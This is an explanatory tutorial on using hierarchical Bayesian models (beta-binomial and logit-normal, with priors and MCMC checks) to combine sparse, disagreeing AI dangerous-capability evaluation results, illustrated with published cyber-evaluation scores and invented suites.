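# Combining sparse and conflicting AI evaluation results with hierarchical Bayesian models

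## What it means to pool evaluation results

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system has knowledge or skills that could help someone cause serious harm, for instance by attacking computer networks or making a biological weapon. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies and governments base highly consequential release decisions partly on such tests. The evidence usually comes from a few small suites, which are sets of tasks scored together. Different organisations run them in different ways, and the results often disagree. A hierarchical Bayesian model estimates the success rates on all the suites together, so that each result informs the other estimates. Statisticians call this pooling, and the data help determine how much the model pools.

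Results from April 2026 for one AI system, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, show why pooling results is difficult. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, examined the system's skill at cyberattacks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level "capture the flag" challenges, in which it must break into a computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. It completed "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, in 3 of 10 attempts. It never completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which centres on industrial control equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-network part, so the result reveals little about its ability to attack industrial equipment. Someone judging whether the system can carry out an attack on its own must decide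 what 73%, 30% and zero jointly imply. These figures all come from one institute, and results from the developer or academic groups may suggest a different conclusion.

### Why the results are few and why they conflict

Cost limits the number of evaluation results. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) notes that a single task on some benchmarks can use hundreds of dollars' worth of tokens, the units of text by which developers meter an AI system's work. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks that does not target dangerous capabilities, reports that one full run cost about $285 for the cheapest AI system and $30,581 for GPT-6 Astra, which also had the highest pass rate. For each system, between 83% and 99% of the cost went to tasks it never solved. Repeated runs are therefore most expensive for the strongest systems, which most need testing.

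Long, realistic tasks are also scarce. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) drew on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, but The Last Ones counts as a single task, which each AI system attempted five times, using up to 100 million tokens per run. Tests that involve people provide even less data. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* explains that experts who probe a system by hand usually try each scenario only once, and that studies of how much an AI system helps human volunteers take too long to cover every domain of concern. Evaluators cannot safely test some capabilities, so they substitute harmless proxy tasks. Much of the material is sensitive, which makes it hard for outsiders to rerun a test or add to it.

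Suites disagree partly by chance, especially when a suite has only ten attempts, and partly because testers follow different procedures. McFadyen and colleagues ran six AI systems through five benchmarks with the same scaffold, the software that gives an AI system its tools and manages its attempts. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, raising the budget from 64,000 tokens to 5 million added about 12 percentage points on average. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, raising it from 16 million to 30 million added 0.3 points. Letting the systems submit further answers multiplied scores by 1.11 on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and by 1.71 on Humanity's Last Exam. Two testers could therefore give the same system the same questions and correctly report quite different scores. Suites also disagree because systems perform better at some tasks than others.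 AISI found that performance varies greatly from one area of cybersecurity to another.

### What ten attempts can establish

Suppose Mythos Preview had some fixed probability θ of completing The Last Ones on any one attempt. Bayesian analysis starts from a *prior*, a probability distribution that describes what the analyst believes about θ before seeing the result. The simplest choice treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. The *likelihood* is the probability of the observed result for each possible value of θ. For 3 successes in 10 attempts, it equals 120 θ³(1 − θ)⁷, which is about 27% if θ is 0.3 and under 1% if θ is 0.7. The analyst multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales the product so that the total probability is 1. This gives the *posterior*, the distribution that describes what the analyst believes about θ after seeing the result.

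Here the posterior has a mean of 33%, and its central 95% runs from 11% to 61%. Statisticians call this range a 95% *credible interval*, meaning that θ lies inside it with probability 95%, given the prior and the assumptions. The posterior also gives probabilities that can't be calculated from "3 out of 10" alone, such as the probability that θ exceeds one half, which is about 11%.

With so few attempts, the prior noticeably affects the estimate. A sceptic whose prior was equivalent to having already seen eight extra failures would get a mean of 20% instead of 33%. After 30 successes in 100 attempts, the two analysts' means would be 28% and 30%, and the choice of prior would hardly matter. More attempts would settle many such disagreements, but evaluators lack them. AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. The same calculation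 gives an interval of 31% to 83%, so success rates between 31% and 61% remain credible for both versions.

If the analyst cannot run more attempts on a suite, the obvious alternative is to use results from other suites. A hierarchical model builds each suite's prior from these results, so the analyst does not have to invent it.

### Separate, merged or partly pooled

Consider an invented AI system that four sources have tested on finding and exploiting flaws in small programs, with one attempt at each task.

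| Suite | Source | Successes | Observed rate | 95% credible interval, taken alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | developer | 14 of 20 | 70% | 48% to 85% |
| B | government institute | 3 of 10 | 30% | 11% to 61% |
| C | independent tester | 4 of 8 | 50% | 21% to 79% |
| D | academic group | 1 of 6 | 17% | 4% to 58% |

An analyst who treats the suites separately reports the table as it stands. The table is accurate, but its intervals are too wide to be much help in making a decision, and readers can cite whichever suite supports the view they already hold. Separate treatment also ignores evidence, because three other results on similar tasks surely bear on how seriously to take one success in six.

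Merging treats all 44 attempts as one sample. The system succeeded in 22, so the estimate is 50%, with an interval of 36% to 64%. Merging assumes that the true rate is the same on every suite. Suite A also dominates the estimate simply because it is the largest. More data makes the problem worse. If each suite were ten times larger with the same observed rates, the merged interval would narrow to between 45% and 55%, while the rates on A, B and D would be far outside it at 70%, 30% and 17%.

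Partial pooling assumes that the true rates differ but come from a common distribution, and it estimates that distribution along with the rates. Each suite's estimate shifts from its observed rate towards the common mean, which is called shrinkage. The shift is larger when the suite is small and when the suites seem to differ little. The estimate for D, with six attempts, would rise considerably from 17%, while the estimate for A would fall by less.

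The standard example is Rubin (1981). *Estimation in Parallel Randomized Experiments* analysed experiments at eight schools that had coached pupils for the SAT, an American college admission test. The estimated gains ran from −3 to 28 points, with standard errors (the typical size of the chance error) of 9 to 18. Phil (2014), a contributor to the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, works through School A, which had the gain of 28 and a standard error of 15. Using only School A's data, the best estimate of its effect is 28. But a significance test cannot reject the hypothesis that coaching had the same effect at every school, and if it did, the best estimate for all of them is 8. Rubin assumed that each school's true effect was drawn from a normal distribution with unknown mean and spread. Setting the spread to zero gives every school the merged estimate, while letting it go to infinity gives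 each school its separate estimate. Estimating the spread from the data put School A's effect at about 10 points, with a 50% probability that it was between 7 and 16.

Rubin was particularly interested in the school with the largest observed effect, just as anyone checking test results for danger is interested in the most alarming score. The highest of several noisy scores is usually high partly by luck, and partial pooling corrects for that. The correction would be a mistake if the test suite with the highest score had measured something the others missed.

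Phil gives a second example of an estimate that departs far from its own data, from a survey of radon, a radioactive gas, in Minnesota homes. In one county the survey had measured only two homes, and their average was 500 becquerels per cubic metre. Counties with more than 100 measurements had averages between 83 and 136. A hierarchical model with a couple of explanatory variables estimated the sparse county's average at 192, give or take 29. A commenter objected that this estimate looks reasonable only because it agrees with the assumptions that produced it. The reply cited cross-validation, in which the model predicts measurements held back from it, but the commenter answered that this check had covered only counties with more than 50 measurements. The objection also applies to AI evaluation, where the suites that gain most from pooling have the fewest results to check it against.

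### Exchangeability

The case for partial pooling rests on a judgement called exchangeability. *Bayesian Theory* (Bernardo and Smith, 2000) defines it as a property of an assessor's beliefs. Unknown quantities are exchangeable for an assessor if shuffling their labels would leave the assessor's joint probabilities unchanged. Attempts at a task are exchangeable if their order doesn't affect their probability, so that success-failure-failure is as probable as failure-failure-success. The true rates on suites A to D are exchangeable if an assessor who learned the four values, but not which belonged to which suite, would find every assignment equally probable. The assessor makes this judgement before seeing any results.

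Exchangeability differs from independence. If an analyst treats the attempts as independent, then, as Bernardo and Smith stress, past attempts carry no information about future ones. Exchangeability allows the analyst to learn from past attempts. Under the uniform prior used above, the probability of success on the first attempt is 1/2, and after one success, the probability of success on the next is 2/3. The attempts are linked because they share an unknown success rate, and they would be independent only for someone who knew that rate.

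Suites can be exchangeable even if their rates differ, as long as nobody can tell in advance which suite will have the higher rate. Merging their results requires the rates to be equal. Bernardo and Smith give the example of several laboratories measuring one substance by different procedures. The measurements within each laboratory may be exchangeable, but the combined list is not, because it matters which laboratory a number came from.

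In the 1930s the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved what this judgement implies. Write $x_i = 1$ for a success and $x_i = 0$ for a failure. If the sequence is exchangeable and could continue without end, then for some distribution $Q$

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\int_0^1 \prod_{i=1}^{n}\theta^{x_i}(1-\theta)^{1-x_i}\,dQ(\theta).$$

Exchangeable results behave like independent draws from an unknown distribution. Poirier (2010), in *Exchangeability, Representation Theorems, and Subjectivity*, describes them as mixtures of independent coin-tossing experiments, as if someone had picked a coin of unknown bias and tossed it repeatedly. Imperial College London's *The De Finetti 0-1 Representation Theorem* explains how the formula corresponds to Bayesian analysis: the product inside the integral is the likelihood, $Q$ is the prior, and θ is the share of successes in an endless run of attempts.

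A hierarchical model applies this reasoning twice. If the attempts within each suite are exchangeable, each suite has its own rate θ. If the rates are also exchangeable across suites, then by a more general version of the theorem they behave like independent draws from an unknown common distribution. Bernardo and Smith derive the model's three layers this way: results given the rates, rates given the common distribution, and beliefs about that distribution. The theorem doesn't specify the shape of the common distribution, so making it normal, as Rubin did, is a further assumption.

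The condition that the sequence could continue without end also matters. Two draws without replacement from an urn holding one red ball and one blue ball are exchangeable, but the second colour is always the opposite of the first, which no mixture of coin-tosses can guarantee. Bernardo and Smith show that the error from assuming such a mixture is negligible when the observed items belong to a much longer exchangeable series. That is easy to accept for attempts at a task, but for suites the assessor has to regard the four available as a few of the many that similar testers might have written.

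*Bayesian Data Analysis*, the textbook by Gelman and colleagues, says that in practice "ignorance implies exchangeability" (quoted in lecture notes from the University of Helsinki). Rubin's schools could be treated as exchangeable because, according to a passage quoted in *Hierarchical Bayesian Modeling*, nobody had prior reason to think that any programme was better than another, or that some were more alike than others. AI evaluators often know more. An assessor who knows that the developer allowed fifty times as many tokens as the academic group has reason to expect a higher rate on suite A. The model then has to include the token budget, and the assessor can judge the rates exchangeable only after allowing for it.

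### From coaching programmes to AI systems

The idea is older than Rubin's paper. A commenter on Phil's post traces the same kind of model to work by William Cochran and Frank Yates in 1937 and 1938, and recalls that Rubin, Cochran's doctoral student, had not known of it. Medical researchers use the same structure, called random-effects meta-analysis, with clinical trials in place of schools. Each trial has its own true effect, and the analysis estimates the average of these effects and how much they vary.

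AI evaluators began using hierarchical Bayesian models later than researchers in other fields. In 2025 AISI researchers released HiBayES, a software package for fitting such models to test results. In February 2026 the US standards agency NIST applied a closely related family, generalised linear mixed models, to the results of 22 AI systems on three benchmarks. NIST's *New Report* describes these models as established in other fields but not commonly used by AI evaluators, and finds that they often reduce uncertainty but require extra assumptions. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares four ways of estimating the uncertainty in scores. On tests of AI agents, hierarchical Bayesian models gave the most stable estimates as data became scarcer. Their estimates of how much extra reasoning helped were four times less sensitive to the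 amount of data than those from the cluster bootstrap, a method that resamples whole groups of results.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) fits one model across nine agent benchmarks, because each benchmark alone covers too few scaffolds to separate their effects from those of the AI systems. Pooling separates these effects only where benchmarks share AI systems or scaffolds. If two groups of results share neither, the model still produces a comparison between them, and the estimate can be stable even though it comes from the prior rather than the data.

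## Preparing the evidence: what is being estimated and what each result records

The analyst can combine results from the four suites in the invented example only if the suites measured the same thing, or if the analyst knows how their measurements differed. The first step is therefore to state exactly which quantity the model should estimate, and the second is to build a table showing how each source produced its result.

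### Choosing the target quantity

The question "can this AI system exploit software flaws?" has several numerical answers, including the success rate per attempt and the share of tasks that the system solves at least once in several attempts. An analyst might also want to estimate the best performance that anyone could get from the system with good tools and a generous budget.

These answers can differ widely. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's report on one of its AI systems, includes results on MiniF2F, a benchmark of formal mathematical proofs. The system proved 50% of the statements with one attempt at each and 80% with 32 attempts at each. On AIME 25, the 30 problems of a 2025 American school mathematics competition, it scored 89% without tools and 99% with them.

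The average success rate per attempt does not determine the rate over several attempts. Suppose that attempts are independent and that task $i$ has success probability $p_i$. The expected share of $N$ tasks that the system solves at least once in $k$ attempts is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right].$$

If every $p_i$ on MiniF2F were 0.5, the system would prove practically every statement within 32 attempts. It proved only 80%, so the statements must differ greatly in difficulty, and the system had very little chance on about a fifth of them. Converting a score for one attempt into a score for 32 therefore requires the results for each task.

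Whether to estimate the success rate per attempt or over many attempts depends on the threat. Someone who searches for flaws in a private copy of a program can keep trying, so the rate over many attempts matters. If one failed attempt would expose the attacker, the rate per attempt matters more.

The best achievable performance is harder to estimate because it is a maximum. Every test uses one set-up, and a better one might raise the score, so each result is a lower bound, apart from luck. Averaging the results of weak and strong set-ups would give a figure below what the strong ones had already achieved. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) give an example in *Frontier Lag* of how small shortfalls accumulate. If nine separate features of a test each preserve 95% of the achievable performance, together they preserve only 63%. Gringras and Salahshoor point out that real features interact, so the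 figure is only illustrative.

In the invented example, the target is the success rate per attempt at finding and exploiting flaws in small programs, with command-line tools, a budget of one million tokens and the developer's safeguards turned off. Suites tested with other budgets can stay in the pool if the model accounts for the difference. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) were stricter in *EvalSafetyGap*, their review of 373 studies of AI evaluation and safety. They avoided numerical comparisons wherever differences in procedure changed what the studies were estimating.

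### What to record about each result

Each row of the evidence table describes one result and identifies the AI system, its checkpoint (the saved version tested), and the suite, including its version. Small differences can matter. For example, *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), another NVIDIA report, lists scores of 55.2% for its system and 52.8% for a compressed copy on Multi-Challenge, a test of instruction-following in long conversations.

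The row also needs the numbers of successes and trials, the number of tasks, and the number of runs per task. Crashed runs belong in a separate entry, because a crash is not evidence of whether the system could have solved the problem. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of a mathematics contest for AI systems, tested eight configurations of one system on ten problems, and two of the configurations crashed. The row should also include the number of attempts allowed per problem. The same study compared a system that had three attempts with one that had eight, and acknowledged that this difference confounded the comparison.

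The row should next record the scaffold, the token budget and the scoring rule, including the name of any AI system that judged the answers. Labels need checking even in detailed reports, because they can be inconsistent. For example, *Nemotron 3 Super* lists a software engineering score of 60.47% under the OpenHands scaffold in one table and under OpenCode in another. The row should also show whether safeguards were on, because a system that refuses a task gets the same score as one that cannot do it. Finally, it should include who ran the test, who reported it, whether either developed the system, and the dates of the test and of publication.

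Most published results lack much of this information. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard format for recording it and describes a public repository of results covering more than 22,000 AI systems. The format has fields for the source, the settings and the meaning of the score, and an optional companion file holds the outcome of each task. The results came in 31 original formats. On average across these formats, only 30% of records gave the number of samples behind the score, and 23% gave the maximum output length. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 50,000 combinations of AI system, benchmark and metric and found that 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Where a developer and an outside tester had both reported on the same system and benchmark, the outside testers gave 16.6% of these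 settings on average and the developers gave none.

Academic papers have similar gaps. Gringras and Salahshoor found that only 18.4% of the full papers they examined stated when the test took place. Of the papers that tested systems with an optional reasoning mode, 21.2% stated whether it was on. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item reporting checklist.

If a setting such as the token budget is missing, the analyst should record it as missing rather than assume a default. A Bayesian model can then treat it as another unknown quantity, which usually widens the interval for the success rate.

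### Recovering counts from percentages

A percentage alone does not show how many attempts it is based on. A published 17% could mean 1 success in 6 attempts, as on suite D, or 4 in 24. With 4 in 24, suite D's interval would narrow to between 7% and 36%.

An analyst can often reconstruct the counts. If the source gives a number of attempts below 100, a percentage rounded to a whole number matches only one number of successes. If the source gives a standard error $s$, the number of attempts is roughly $p(1-p)/s^2$, where $p$ is the observed rate. For example, a score of 50% with a standard error of 10 points implies about 25 attempts. Both methods assume every attempt counts equally and earns either full credit or none. The second also assumes the attempts are independent.

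Published decimals give further clues, as a comparison in *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) shows. The Amazon researchers describe how they trained an AI system and compare it with nine others. They took the scores of six of these from public sources and listed the origin of every figure. They note two cases where sources disagree about the same checkpoint.

| AI system and suite | Score (%) | Published by | Counts that fit the score |
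|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, AIME 25 | 92.92 | Red Hat AI | 223 of 240 (8 runs) |
| Qwen3.5-122B, AIME 25 | 90.36 | NVIDIA | 759 of 840 (28 runs) or 1,735 of 1,920 (64 runs), among others |
| Qwen3.5-122B, AIME 25 | 89.48 | Li Auto | 859 of 960 (32 runs) |
| GPT-OSS-120B, Multi-Challenge | 58.29 | NVIDIA | unknown |
| GPT-OSS-120B, Multi-Challenge | 45.34 | Scale AI, the suite's owner | unknown |

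The run counts are reconstructions that assume each run covered all 30 AIME problems. Eight is the smallest number of runs that can produce 92.92%, and 32 is the smallest that can produce 89.48%. Too many different run counts could produce NVIDIA's score to infer the actual one.

The three AIME scores span 3.4 percentage points, or about one problem out of 30, so they hardly conflict. Red Hat AI's figure comes from its page for a compressed copy of Qwen3.5-122B, so an analyst would need to check whether the compressed or the original model produced it.

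The Multi-Challenge scores differ by 13 points. Scale AI replaced the judge and changed 54 questions on 3 February 2026, and the lower score comes from the revised suite. NVIDIA's higher score may come from the earlier version. The table should list the two versions as separate suites unless the analyst can confirm that both scores come from the same one.

Chang and colleagues needed one score for each system and benchmark. They preferred the benchmark owner's leaderboard, then the developer's figure, and rejected any score reported without a matching version. For Mistral Small 4, they rejected the developer's 63.6 on a programming benchmark because it was reported without a version, and used another company's 57.9. This rule suits a comparison table, but an analyst fitting a hierarchical model should keep every separate run, because choosing one score hides the disagreement that the model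 is meant to estimate.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Different publications sometimes report the same run. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* uses officially reported scores for competing systems when available. Its 92.5% for GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 25 matches the figure that Chang and colleagues took from OpenAI, the system's developer. An analyst who collected results from both NVIDIA and OpenAI would probably enter the same measurement twice.

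In the invented example, suppose the developer's result of 14 of 20 on suite A also appeared in a trade magazine, and the analyst entered it as a fifth suite. The merged estimate would rise from 50% to 56%, and its interval would narrow from 28 percentage points to 24, even though nobody had run another attempt. A hierarchical model would also treat the duplicate as a separate suite that agreed perfectly with suite A, so it would underestimate how much suites differ and shrink the other estimates too strongly.

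Updated results can also overlap with earlier ones. If the government institute first reports 3 successes in 10 attempts on suite B and later reports 7 in 20 for all attempts so far, the second report adds only 10 new attempts, 4 of them successful. Composite scores can overlap with the scores they combine. The testing company Artificial Analysis publishes both individual benchmark scores and indices that combine several benchmarks, so a table that includes an index and its components counts some results twice.

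Repeated runs add less evidence than you might expect from their number. Thirty-two runs of AIME 25 produce 960 trials on 30 problems. These trials measure performance on those problems precisely but performance on new problems much less so, because runs of the same problem tend to succeed or fail together.

Finding duplicates takes deliberate effort. Ulurmak and Kurban found 527 duplicates among the 2,734 records they retrieved, and when a study had several versions they kept the most complete one. Batzner and colleagues' repository flags records that share an AI system, benchmark, metric and evaluator. It keeps all of them because some may be separate runs, and it links each corrected record to the one it replaces. This check could miss a copied score if the record lists the organisation that copied it as the evaluator. The evidence table therefore needs a field for the original run and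 another for any overlap with other rows.

### Results that nobody published

The table may also omit results, which biases the pooled estimate if the omissions depend on the scores. For example, a developer might run many suites of ten tasks each, with a true success rate of 50% on every suite, but publish only those on which its AI system solved four tasks or fewer. The published scores would average 34% and vary about half as much as the full set, so a hierarchical model fitted to them would give an estimate that is too low and understate its uncertainty. An academic group that published only striking successes would bias the estimate upward.

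Outsiders can seldom check for such gaps. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of the pairs of AI system and benchmark in their collection had results from only one party. Reporting by the developer alone was more common for agent benchmarks (15.1%) than for safety benchmarks (0.8%). Gaps can also cover a whole type of task. Chang and colleagues list public scores for the system Ring-flash-2.0 on only 3 of their 20 benchmarks. All three test mathematics, programming or science questions, and none tests work with tools. The missing scores may reflect cost rather than concealment, but any estimate of how well the system works with tools from pooling these scores would still be a guess.

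The best protection against missing results is a list of every suite each source planned or ran, whether or not the results were published. Testers could provide one by registering their plans in advance. However, the field for a link to such a plan was empty for all 635 benchmarks that Reuel and colleagues examined. Without a list, the analyst can add plausible missing results and see how far the estimate moves. In the invented example, leaving out the academic group's result of 1 of 6 would raise the merged rate from 50% to 55%.

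### A sample row

The row for suite B in the invented example could look like this, with its fields listed downwards:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| AI system and checkpoint | invented system, version of 2 March 2026, uncompressed |
| Suite and version | B, version 1.1, all tasks |
| Quantity measured | success rate per attempt |
| Successes and trials | 3 of 10, as published |
| Tasks and repeats | 10 tasks, one run of each |
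| Crashed runs | none |
| Scaffold | command line and Python, no memory between tasks |
| Token budget | 1 million per attempt |
| Attempts allowed | 1 |
| Scoring rule | automatic check that the exploit worked, no partial credit |
| Safeguards | off |
| Source | government institute, which ran and reported the test |
| Dates | tested 9 March 2026, published 30 March 2026 |
| Original run and overlap | first report of this run, no known overlap |
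| Other suites run but not published | unknown |

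## Fitting a partial-pooling model to a few small suites

Once the counts are in the evidence table, the analyst must decide how far to move each suite's estimate towards the others. The simplest partial-pooling model for counts, the *beta-binomial*, determines this using two parameters shared by all suites, a mean $m$ and a concentration $k$. The concentration is high when the suites' true rates are close together.

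### The beta-binomial model

The model has two layers. Within suite $j$, every attempt has the same success probability $\theta_j$, so the number of successes $y_j$ in $n_j$ attempts follows a binomial distribution. Across suites, the probabilities come from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves over the range from 0 to 1:

$$y_j \sim \text{Binomial}(n_j,\theta_j), \qquad \theta_j \sim \text{Beta}\big(km,\;k(1-m)\big).$$

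The uniform prior in the earlier calculations is the case $m = 1/2$ and $k = 2$. The between-suite standard deviation of the true rates is $\sqrt{m(1-m)/(k+1)}$. If $m$ is 0.3, this is 26 percentage points for $k = 2$, 14 points for $k = 10$ and 6 points for $k = 50$.

Suppose for now that the analyst knows $m$ and $k$. For one suite, the prior is proportional to $\theta^{km-1}(1-\theta)^{k(1-m)-1}$ and the likelihood to $\theta^{y}(1-\theta)^{n-y}$. Multiplying them adds the exponents, so the posterior is another beta distribution. Its mean is

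$$\frac{y+km}{n+k}\;=\;\frac{k}{n+k}\,m\;+\;\frac{n}{n+k}\cdot\frac{y}{n}.$$

The common distribution has the same effect on the estimate as adding $k$ attempts to the suite, of which a fraction $m$ succeed. The right-hand side is a weighted average of the common mean and the suite's own success rate, and the weight on the common mean falls as the suite grows.

### Four uneven suites

A second invented example applies the formula to four suites more uneven than A to D. They all test one AI system, with one attempt per task, and the analyst fixes $m$ at 0.3 and $k$ at 10.

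| Suite (invented) | Result | Observed rate | Weight on common mean | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 5 | 0.00 | 67% | 0.20 |
| 2 | 2 of 10 | 0.20 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 3 | 6 of 10 | 0.60 | 50% | 0.45 |
| 4 | 30 of 60 | 0.50 | 14% | 0.47 |

Suite 1's estimate moves furthest, because its five attempts count for only half as much as the common distribution. The rise from zero is reasonable, since a system with a true rate of 30% would fail all five attempts 17% of the time. The estimates for suites 2 and 3 both move halfway to 0.3. That is 5 percentage points for suite 2 and 15 for suite 3, which started three times as far away. Suite 4 has enough attempts to keep its estimate close to its observed rate, and it replaces suite 3 as the highest.

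Merging all 85 attempts would give an estimated success rate of 45% for every suite, including suite 1, whose tasks the system has never solved. Partial pooling leaves a lot of uncertainty about suite 1, with a 95% credible interval of 5% to 43%. Analyzing that suite alone with a uniform prior gives an interval of 0.4% to 46%.

### Estimating the mean and the concentration

In practice nobody knows $m$ and $k$, so the full model gives them priors and estimates them from all the suites. The probability of a suite's result, averaged over its unknown rate, is

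$$p(y\mid m,k)=\binom{n}{y}\,\frac{B\big(km+y,\;k(1-m)+n-y\big)}{B\big(km,\;k(1-m)\big)},$$

where $B$ is the beta function, which has standard software routines. The product of these probabilities over the suites is the likelihood for $m$ and $k$. Each suite's estimate is then the average of the shrinkage formula over all combinations of $m$ and $k$, weighted by their posterior probability.

A small version of the full model needs no special software. In this version, the concentration $k$ is 2, 10 or 50 with equal prior probability, and $m$ has a uniform prior. The four results change the probabilities of these values of $k$ only from one third each to 33%, 42% and 25%.

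| Suite (invented) | Estimate if k = 2 | If k = 10 | If k = 50 | Averaged over k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (0 of 5) | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| 2 (2 of 10) | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| 3 (6 of 10) | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 4 (30 of 60) | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

The estimates for $k = 10$ differ from the earlier ones because the data put $m$ nearer 0.38 than 0.3. The estimate for suite 4 hardly depends on $k$, but even with $m$ held at 0.3, the estimate for suite 1 rises from 0.09 at $k = 2$ to 0.27 at $k = 50$. The data give little evidence about $k$. The four results are only 1.3 times as probable under $k = 10$ as under $k = 2$, and only 2.6 times as probable under $k = 10$ as they would be if all four true rates were equal.

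More attempts would help only up to a point. Suppose the analyst knew every suite's true rate exactly. Four suites would still provide only four draws from the common distribution. If that distribution is normal, a 95% confidence interval for its standard deviation runs from 0.57 to 3.7 times the value observed in the four draws. Six suites narrow the range to between 0.62 and 2.5 times, and twenty to between 0.76 and 1.5 times. With three to six suites, therefore, the prior for the spread does much of the work. (A fifth suite that conflicted with the rest would raise the estimated spread and weaken the shrinkage everywhere.)

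### The logit-normal version

Many analysts prefer to model the log-odds of success, $\log[\theta/(1-\theta)]$, which statisticians call the *logit*. It runs from minus to plus infinity, so a normal distribution can describe how it varies:

$$\log\frac{\theta_j}{1-\theta_j}=\mu+\tau z_j,\qquad z_j\sim\text{Normal}(0,1).$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean log-odds and $\tau$ is the between-suite spread on the logit scale. For a mean rate of 0.3, concentrations of 2, 10 and 50 correspond to $\tau$ near 2.2, 0.74 and 0.31. This version has no simple shrinkage formula, but it shrinks the estimates in the same way, and a small $\tau$ acts like a large $k$. Its advantage is that the analyst can add terms to the right-hand side, such as one for the token budget, or further layers, such as tasks within suites and suites within domains.

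### Choosing a prior for the spread

Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, used Rubin's coaching data to compare priors on the between-school standard deviation. A uniform prior worked well with all eight schools, but with only the first three it left a long tail of implausibly large values. Overestimating this standard deviation shrinks the school estimates too little. A half-Cauchy prior, which peaks at zero and declines slowly, removed most of the tail. Gelman set its scale at 25 points, a little above the spread expected for such programmes. He recommends starting with the uniform prior and changing to something like the half-Cauchy when there are fewer than about five groups.

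Gelman also warned against the then-popular inverse-gamma prior with tiny parameters. It has a sharp peak near zero, although analysts had adopted it as a neutral choice. Data from a few groups can never rule out a spread of zero, so the peak remains in the posterior and produces too much shrinkage. A later post on his blog, *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters* (2018), favoured a half-normal prior with scale 1, which is the positive half of a standard normal curve.

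A *prior predictive check* shows what a prior implies before the analyst looks at any results. The analyst draws a mean and a spread from their priors, draws a true rate for each suite, simulates counts for suites of the actual sizes, and repeats this many times. Suppose the mean is 50%. If $\tau$ is 10, nearly two thirds of suites have true rates below 1% or above 99%. If $\tau$ is 0.1, 95% of suites have true rates between 45% and 55%. Few people who know AI evaluations would believe either. If $\tau$ is 1, the 95% range is 12% to 88%, which is much more plausible for suites from different organisations.

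The check matters because a prior can look vague and still pool strongly. Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2024), in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, fitted a beta-binomial model to 19 image-recognition tasks. To allow a wide range of values, they gave the prior successes $km$ and the prior failures $k(1-m)$ exponential distributions with a mean of 10,000 each. Each task had between 711 and 73,728 test images, enough for the data to outweigh the prior. On the four invented suites, the same prior would pool the results almost completely, because the probability it assigns to a concentration $k$ below 100 is about 1 in 20,000.

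Past evaluations can also guide the choice of $k$. *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation* (Ergun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry to the AIMS competition, a contest to predict whether AI systems will succeed on benchmark items after seeing at most 31 outcomes. The entry uses the shrinkage formula with $k$ fixed at 2 and $m$ taken from public results. Ergun and colleagues reran it with other values of $k$ on 79 pairs of AI system and benchmark. Its average squared error, on a scale where always predicting 50% scores 0.25, was 0.208 for $k = 0.5$, 0.200 for $k = 2$, 0.209 for $k = 8$ and 0.229 for $k = 32$. Taking $m$ from public results did not help on these pairs, since a constant $m$ of 0.5 scored very slightly better. The method had been tuned on the same 79 pairs, so the exact ranking is weak evidence, but the increase in error from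 strong pooling is large. A somewhat higher $k$ would be reasonable for suites that all test one skill, since they differ less than these benchmarks do.

### Fitting the model and checking the fit

The beta-binomial model has only two shared unknowns, so a computer can evaluate the posterior on a grid of values. Larger models need *Markov chain Monte Carlo*, which moves through the possible parameter values and visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. The analyst uses the visited values as a sample from the posterior.

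The sampler can fail without any obvious sign, so analysts run several chains from different starting points and compare them. Luettgau and colleagues run four, discard the first 2,000 steps of each and keep the next 2,000 to 4,000. They check that there are almost no *divergences*, which are steps where the numerical approximation broke down, and that R-hat, a statistic that compares the variation between chains with the variation within them, is close to 1. The effective sample size, which allows for the similarity of successive steps, should be at least the number of steps kept per chain. A model with a badly chosen prior can still pass all these checks, because they test only whether the sampler explored the posterior properly.

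Hierarchical models are hard to sample when the spread $\tau$ may be close to zero. If the sampler works directly with the suites' log-odds, a small $\tau$ forces them into a narrow band around $\mu$, and steps that suit a large $\tau$ overshoot that band. The *non-centred* form avoids this by sampling the standardised deviations $z_j$, whose scale does not depend on $\tau$, and computing the log-odds from them, as in the equation above. This form usually works well for small suites. *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters* notes that either form can be slow, depending on the data, so an analyst who sees many divergences should try the other one.

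### HiBayES in practice

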